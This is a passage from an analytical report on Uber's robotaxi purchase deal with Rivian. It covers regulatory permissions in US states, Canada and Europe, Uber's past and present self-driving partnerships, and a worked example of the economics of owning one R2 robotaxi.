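Florida has no equivalent of these permits. A 2019 state law allows fully autonomous cars to operate without a person inside. The car must comply with federal standards, be able to obey traffic law, and bring itself to a safe stop if its driving system fails. A robotaxi service also needs at least $1 million of liability insurance. Cities and counties cannot add their own permits, fees or taxes, although airports and seaports may charge for access.

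Rivian would not need to submit a safety case to Florida or complete a minimum number of test miles before launching in Miami. If its software were ready in October 2028, it could carry paying passengers there that year, but it would be too late to start the CPUC process for a San Francisco launch in 2028. The Miami launch is therefore more likely to happen that year than the San Francisco one.

Where the permit process is lighter, the driving is no easier, and Rivian and Uber would decide almost entirely by themselves whether the car was safe enough. A bad crash there could also count against Rivian in California, where applicants must submit their recent federal crash reports.

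### Losing permission after launch

California can withdraw part of a permission it has granted, as it did with Waymo in November 2026. On 5 November, three Waymo cars drove into a closed section of Route 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. The next day, another tried to pass highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic on Interstate 280. On 11 November, the DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways, according to Potter in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*.

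The DMV called Waymo's freeway driving an "imminent hazard", which under its rules means that a severe injury is substantially likely unless the department acts before it finishes investigating. The definition does not require that anyone has been hurt, and Waymo reported no injuries or collisions on Route 101. According to *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA* (2026), the order covered both Waymo's deployment permit and its driverless testing permit. Waymo therefore could not continue on freeways as a driverless test, but it can still test there with people at the wheel.

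Waymo had already tried to fix the problem. It stopped using freeways in May after its cars entered construction zones. It then recalled 3,871 vehicles for a software update, according to eWeek's *Waymo Pulls Nearly 4,000 Robotaxis From Freeways After Recall*, and returned to freeways later in the year. The DMV now wants proof that the cars can reliably handle construction zones and emergency vehicles, and it has not set a date for lifting the order.

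The DMV has no authority in Florida, but Waymo also stopped freeway rides in Miami, Phoenix and Austin, the other places where it offered them (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*). Rivian could face the same choice because it would presumably run much the same software in Miami as in San Francisco. Waymo still carries passengers on city streets, but a similar order would make an R2 much less useful for trips from central San Francisco to the airport, which normally use Route 101 or Interstate 280.

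Cruise lost much more than Waymo. In October 2023, one of its cars dragged a pedestrian whom another vehicle had knocked into its path. The DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits about 16 months after the company had won the right to charge for rides, and Cruise never resumed its robotaxi service. The order against Waymo was narrower and left the company able to recover what it had lost.

### Canada and Europe

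Rivian and Uber plan to expand to 25 cities by the end of 2031 but have not named any in Canada or Europe. The choice will matter because the rules vary as much between Canadian provinces as between California and Florida.

Canada's federal government sets vehicle standards, which manufacturers certify themselves, much as in the United States. The provinces decide which vehicles can drive on their roads. Ontario allows driverless testing under a pilot programme that sets conditions for each participant. Quebec requires a government-approved pilot project for Level 4 cars. In April 2024, British Columbia banned cars operating at Level 3 or above from its public roads. Under those rules, Toronto would be a more realistic first city than Vancouver.

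The European Union requires type approval, in which a public authority checks a vehicle design before the manufacturer can sell it. The EU created a procedure for fully automated vehicles in 2022 but limited it to 1,500 cars of each type a year. That would allow 200 R2s in each of seven cities in the first year, but a fleet of 10,000 would take almost seven years. In 2025, the European Commission announced plans to relax the limits.

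Type approval alone does not permit a robotaxi service. In Germany, for example, a federal authority must approve the car's automated operation, the responsible state authority must approve the area where it will drive, and a qualified person must be available to supervise it remotely. Britain, which has its own system outside the EU, planned to allow pilot services from spring 2026 and to bring its full self-driving law into force in the second half of 2027. A taxi-like pilot there also needs the consent of the local licensing authority, which in London is Transport for London.

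The contract requires Rivian to give Uber only limited help in getting these permissions. Once Rivian has met Milestone 4, it must make "commercially reasonable efforts" to ensure that the cars it sells or leases to Uber can pass homologation or are otherwise broadly fit for import and use. Homologation is the process of showing that a vehicle meets a country's rules. The public text contains no such promise for cars delivered before that milestone.

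Even after Milestone 4, Rivian does not have to meet homologation rules that are "substantially more onerous" than those in certain markets, unless it agrees to in a Deployment Plan. Rivian redacted the names of those markets. If they are the United States and Canada, where manufacturers certify their own cars, Rivian could argue that European type approval goes beyond what it promised. Uber would then have to negotiate for a European R2, and perhaps pay extra.

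## Uber as an owner of robotaxis

Uber usually runs a marketplace in which drivers or robotaxi companies own the cars. Under the ownership model, Uber or a fleet partner buys the cars and bears the costs of depreciation, idle time and repairs.

Idle time is an easily overlooked cost of owning robotaxis. Uber pays nothing when a human driver has no customers, but a robotaxi it owns keeps losing value while parked. In exchange, Uber doesn't have to pay a driver, who usually receives most of the fare.

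Uber's existing rides marketplace had an operating profit of 7.6% of bookings in the second quarter of 2026, according to the company's *Q2 2026 Prepared Remarks* (2026). That is about 76 cents on a $10 ride. A robotaxi that only breaks even therefore leaves Uber worse off if the passenger would have taken an ordinary Uber anyway.

### What "Uber, or its fleet partners" leaves undecided

Rivian and Uber said in their press release that they expect "Uber, or its fleet partners" to buy the first 10,000 cars. Each Deployment Plan will settle who owns or leases the cars in its market. But the purchase guarantee binds Uber, so Uber would presumably have to buy any cars that no partner wanted.

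The company that buys the robotaxis may not be the one that bears the risk. If the buyer pays $65,000 for an R2 and expects to resell it for $15,000 after five years, but it is worthless by then, another party may bear the unexpected $15,000 loss.

| Arrangement | Who loses the $15,000 |
|---|---|
| Uber buys the car | Uber |
| A fleet partner buys it and earns a share of fares | The fleet partner |
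| A fleet partner buys it and Uber guarantees the resale value | Uber |
| An investor buys it and leases it to Uber at a fixed rent | The investor |

If Uber guaranteed the cars' resale value, it could truthfully say it did not own them but still bear much of the loss if their value fell. On Uber's *Q2 2026 Earnings Call* (2026), chief financial officer Balaji Krishnamurthy said the company was working with outside investors on ways to finance robotaxis, but he did not say how they would divide the risk.

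### Uber's first self-driving programme

Uber set up its own self-driving unit in 2015. In December 2016, it began carrying passengers in San Francisco with safety drivers but without the state's testing permit, and California's DMV revoked the cars' registrations within a week. Two months later, Waymo sued Uber, alleging that a former Google engineer had taken trade secrets with him. Uber settled in 2018 with shares worth about $245 million.

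On 18 March 2018, one of Uber's test cars killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a dark road in Tempe, Arizona. Federal investigators found that the software had detected her 5.6 seconds before impact but kept reclassifying her as a vehicle, a bicycle or an unknown object. Each time, it discarded the record of her earlier movement, so it failed to predict that she would cross the car's path. The safety driver was streaming a television programme on her phone.

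Maxwell (2026) writes in *Uber Begins Driverless Robotaxi Tests In Bay Area* that Uber abandoned self-driving nearly ten years ago, but Uber kept its self-driving unit until December 2020. Mathews describes the unit's transfer to Aurora, a developer of self-driving lorries, as a sale for stock. Uber also invested $400 million in Aurora as part of the deal, so it exchanged both the unit and the cash for about a quarter of the company.

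Uber then relied on partners. Under a ten-year agreement from 2022, for example, Motional supplies the cars and the driving system, while Uber supplies passengers and information on where to position the cars. With its purchases from Lucid and Rivian, Uber is again taking on the expense of a fleet, but it has not resumed writing driving software. Its AV Labs team collects data with hundreds of sensor-equipped cars and gives it to partners to train their systems.

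### The Lucid and Nuro deal

Uber's first large purchase agreement was with Lucid, in July 2025. The Uber subsidiary that buys Rivian's shares also bought Lucid's, at a price set by the same kind of 30-day average. The Lucid terms below come from Lucid's *Form 8-K* (2025) and the original contract, and the Nuro figure comes from Carscoops' *Uber Paused Self-Driving After A Fatal Crash* (2026).

| | Lucid and Nuro | Rivian |
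|---|---|---|
| Uber's investment | $300 million in Lucid at once, and $500 million in Nuro | $300 million, then up to $950 million in four conditional payments |
| Permitted use | Robotaxi engineering and general corporate purposes (Lucid's $300 million) | Level 4 development |
| Cars | At least 20,000 over six years | 10,000, then at least 40,000 if the companies agree on a price |
| Driving system | Nuro | Rivian |
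| Purchase conditions | Include production, quality and prompt delivery | Mostly redacted |
| Progress by early December 2026 | Driverless tests on public roads | No publicly known robotaxi prototype |

Uber's deals with Lucid and Rivian expose it to different risks. Lucid has to keep making the ordinary Gravity SUV, meet quality thresholds and fill orders on time. None of the conditions named in Lucid's 8-K depends on Nuro's software, and under the contract Nuro is not Lucid's subcontractor. If Lucid finished the cars and Nuro's software fell behind, Uber might have to buy cars that could not yet drive themselves, unless a redacted clause protects it. Rivian supplies both the car and the self-driving software, and must meet a condition before Uber has to buy any robotaxis.

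Lucid's finances are another risk. The company cut 12% of its American workforce in early 2026, and its shares lost roughly half their value in the six months to March, according to IndustryWeek's *EV Notes* (2026). When an analyst asked in August whether Lucid could still deliver, Khosrowshahi said the carmaker's new chief executive was making necessary cuts. He also pointed to the backing of Saudi Arabia's Public Investment Fund, which is also a large investor in Uber.

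Nuro tested with safety drivers in Houston as well as the Bay Area. Before removing the drivers, it used a closed course in Las Vegas to practise encounters with pedestrians and cars that fail to give way. The headline of Moon's report places the driverless tests in San Francisco, but Faisal lists Palo Alto, Mountain View, Los Altos and Sunnyvale, suburbs about 50 km to the south. In August, Khosrowshahi still expected a launch in 2026, so even the more advanced of Uber's two purchase programmes has been delayed.

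### Uber's other partners

Most of Uber's partners still own their cars. PYMNTS's *Uber Looks to AI and Autonomous Vehicles to Drive Next-Gen Growth* describes Uber's arrangement with the chipmaker Nvidia and the carmaker Stellantis, and TechSpot's *Uber is spending $10 billion to deploy 120,000 robotaxis across 15 cities* (2026) describes its arrangement with Wayve, a British developer. For the ownership of the Waymo, Zoox and WeRide cars, this report relies on Mathews's account of Uber's older agreements.

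| Partner | Owner of the cars | Driving system | Position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | Waymo | Waymo | In service in Austin and Atlanta |
| Motional | Motional | Motional | In service in Las Vegas |
| Zoox | Zoox | Zoox | Planned for Las Vegas, then Los Angeles |
| WeRide | WeRide | WeRide | Further launches announced in Europe |
| Wayve | Apparently Wayve | Wayve | Permits for 15 cars with safety drivers in London, August 2026 |
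| Nvidia and Stellantis | Unclear | Nvidia | First 5,000 cars announced |
| Lucid | Uber or a fleet partner | Nuro | Bay Area launch expected in early 2027 |
| Rivian | Uber or a fleet partner | Rivian | Planned for 2028 |

Uber also plans to launch with Baidu in London and with Pony and Verne in Zagreb. In August, its app offered self-driving cars in seven cities, and the company expected as many as 15 by the end of the year.

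Uber's robotaxi business is smaller than a list of its cities suggests. In November, Khosrowshahi said Uber would have about 700 fully autonomous cars on its platform by the end of 2026 and more than 2,000 by 2027, according to ABC Bourse's *Uber dépasse les attentes de Wall Street* (2026). Uber's customers took 4.1 billion trips in the third quarter, or roughly 315 million a week, secwatch.observer reports. If 700 cars each made 28 trips a day, they would complete about 137,000 trips a week, or about 0.04% of that weekly total.

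### What one R2 robotaxi could earn

Uber and Rivian have kept private most of the figures that determine the economics of ownership, but an example can show which ones matter. The example assumes that Uber buys one R2 robotaxi for $65,000, which is more than the ordinary R2 costs but less than the $70,000 to $80,000 that Khosrowshahi gave for the Lucid.

He also said that daily trips per robotaxi on Uber are often in the mid-20s to low 30s, and the example uses 25. All the other inputs are assumptions, including 100 paid miles and 37 empty miles a day, or about 50,000 miles a year in total.

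| Item | Dollars per day | Assumption |
|---|---|---|
| **Fares** | **300** | 25 trips of 4 miles at $3 a mile |
| Depreciation | 36 | $65,000 over five years, with no resale value |
| Financing | 7 | 8% a year on the car's average value |
| Charging | 11 | 3 miles per kilowatt-hour, at 25 cents |
| Cleaning, parking and depot staff | 45 | A flat daily cost |
| Repairs and tyres | 14 | 10 cents a mile |
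| Remote staff | 36 | One person per 20 cars, day and night, at $30 an hour |
| Insurance | 25 | About $9,000 a year |
| Software fee to Rivian | 16 | $500 a month |
| Payments, customer support and promotions | 30 | 10% of fares |
| **Profit** | **80** | |

With human drivers, Uber would earn about $23 on the same $300 of fares, at its current margin of 7.6%. On these assumptions, owning the car is much more profitable, and Uber would make about $29,000 a year from it. The next table shows the effect of changing one input at a time.

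| Input | Worse case | Daily profit | Better case | Daily profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trips per day | 15 | -$18 | 32 | $148 |
| Fare per mile | $2 | -$10 | $4 | $170 |
| Cars per remote worker | 5 | -$28 | 40 | $98 |
| Software fee per month | $2,000 | $30 | $250 | $88 |
| Insurance per day | $50 | $55 | $15 | $90 |
| Useful life | 3 years | $56 | 7 years | $90 |
| Purchase price | $80,000 | $70 | $50,000 | $90 |

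The purchase price has little effect on profit. An extra $15,000, spread over the car's more than 45,000 trips, costs Uber only about $10 a day. The number of trips, fares and remote staffing matter far more, and a change in any one of them can turn the profit into a loss. The car needs about 17 trips a day to break even and 19 to match what Uber would earn from the same rides with human drivers.

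Smaller shortfalls in trips and fares can also combine to produce a loss. With 20 trips a day at $2.50 a mile, the car would lose about $5 a day. Fares may well fall if several companies put robotaxis in the same city, since each will want to fill its cars. Passengers would then receive much of the saving from removing the driver.

The cost of remote staff depends mostly on Rivian's software, because Uber has to employ more people if the car often stops and needs help. The software fee could matter just as much. A fee of about $2,900 a month would eliminate the entire profit in the first table, so the redacted fee schedule is more important to Uber than a moderate discount on the car.

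### How much capital Uber is putting at risk

At $65,000 each, the first 10,000 R2s would cost $650 million and all 50,000 would cost $3.25 billion. Uber can afford that. It generated $10.1 billion of free cash flow in the year to June 2026, though it also has to pay for share buybacks and its purchase of Delivery Hero, a German food-delivery group.

In August, Uber said it expected to commit more than $10 billion to self-driving cars "over the coming years". That sum also covers shares in developers and infrastructure such as depots. Partners have committed 120,000 cars to Uber's network over several years, and the target for the end of 2026 was 15 cities. TechSpot's headline combines these separate figures, presenting the $10 billion as the cost of deploying 120,000 robotaxis across 15 cities.

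At the R2 example's price, 120,000 cars would cost $7.8 billion, excluding depots and stakes in developers. This helps explain Uber's interest in outside investors. Krishnamurthy said that for every dollar Uber had invested in its partners, they had raised another $2.50 elsewhere. Uber's backing seems to help them attract money, but some of those investors might have invested anyway.

Uber's shareholdings carry their own risk. Changes in the value of its stakes in other companies added $1.6 billion to its pre-tax profit in the second quarter and subtracted $476 million in the third. Those figures cover all its stakes, including ones unrelated to robotaxis.

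In his November statement, Krishnamurthy said Uber would set demanding criteria for investments in both its core business and self-driving cars. When he and Khosrowshahi spoke in August, the company had not yet published a yearly budget for robotaxis, but Krishnamurthy promised to tell investors the effect on profit as large deployments approached.

### Why Uber might want to own cars

Uber's best argument is that it can use human drivers to cover peaks in demand. Suppose a city needs 1,000 cars on a quiet afternoon and 2,500 on Friday night. A company with only robotaxis must either buy 2,500 and leave most of them idle for much of the week or keep passengers waiting on Fridays. Uber could run 1,000 robotaxis almost constantly and use human drivers for the rest. Since 25 trips a day are profitable in the example and 15 are not, keeping the cars busy could decide whether a fleet makes money.

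Uber can also send its existing customers' ride requests to a new car on the car's first day, whereas a new robotaxi service has to persuade people to install its app. Access to Uber's customers is most useful to developers without a well-known app, such as Nuro and Rivian.

The third argument is that Uber needs alternatives to Waymo. Khosrowshahi compares self-driving systems to the AI models behind chatbots, which many competing companies now sell. If he is right, Uber will be able to bargain with several suppliers. Uber also helps those suppliers survive long enough to compete by buying cars and investing early.

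The comparison is weaker when Uber owns the cars. A business can often switch chatbot models in a few days, but an R2 robotaxi depends on Rivian's sensors, computer and software. If Nuro's system turned out to be much better, Uber could buy more Lucids but probably couldn't install Nuro's system in thousands of R2s cheaply. In the marketplace model, it could send more trips to the better supplier.

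Ownership also exposes Uber to losses when a supplier's problem takes cars off the road. If regulators grounded 10,000 R2s for 90 days, depreciation and financing alone would cost Uber about $38 million on the example's assumptions. If a partner owned the cars, the partner would bear that loss.

### Competition with Waymo and Tesla

Waymo is both Uber's partner and its largest robotaxi rival. TTNews reports that Waymo supplies some of Uber's cars in Austin and Atlanta but has launched in other cities on its own app. A Waymo recall in 2026 covered 3,871 vehicles, more than five times the number of driverless cars Uber expects from all its partners by the end of the year.

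In August, Khosrowshahi called Waymo a very important partner and said he believed the service in both cities would continue in 2027, but added that Uber did not want to depend on one company. Mathews had already suggested that Waymo might come to see Uber as a rival once Uber owned a fleet. Both companies have a reason to prepare for a separation, and those preparations could make one more likely.

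Tesla is the only major robotaxi company that does not work with Uber, although Uber tried to reach an agreement, according to Mathews. Tesla offers rides through its own app in Austin and California. It makes its own cars and driving system, so it could expand without paying Uber a share of the fare. Like Waymo, it would still have to own enough cars for busy periods or let some passengers go elsewhere.

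Uber says its share of the ride market in Los Angeles, San Francisco and Phoenix was higher in August 2026 than a year earlier, even in the areas where robotaxis operate. Waymo is active in all three cities, so this is evidence that robotaxi apps don't quickly destroy Uber's business. But Uber gave no percentages, and it may have gained customers from Lyft while losing others to Waymo.

Uber's shares had fallen 13% in 2026 by early August, partly because of investors' fears about robotaxis, according to TechSpot. Szumski (2026) argues in *Uber Earnings*, an analysis for Morningstar, that partnerships in which others own the cars would suit Uber best. But he thinks that option is becoming harder to keep, because Waymo increasingly enters new American cities alone. A shortage of human drivers abroad could also force Uber to adopt robotaxis before they are cheap enough.
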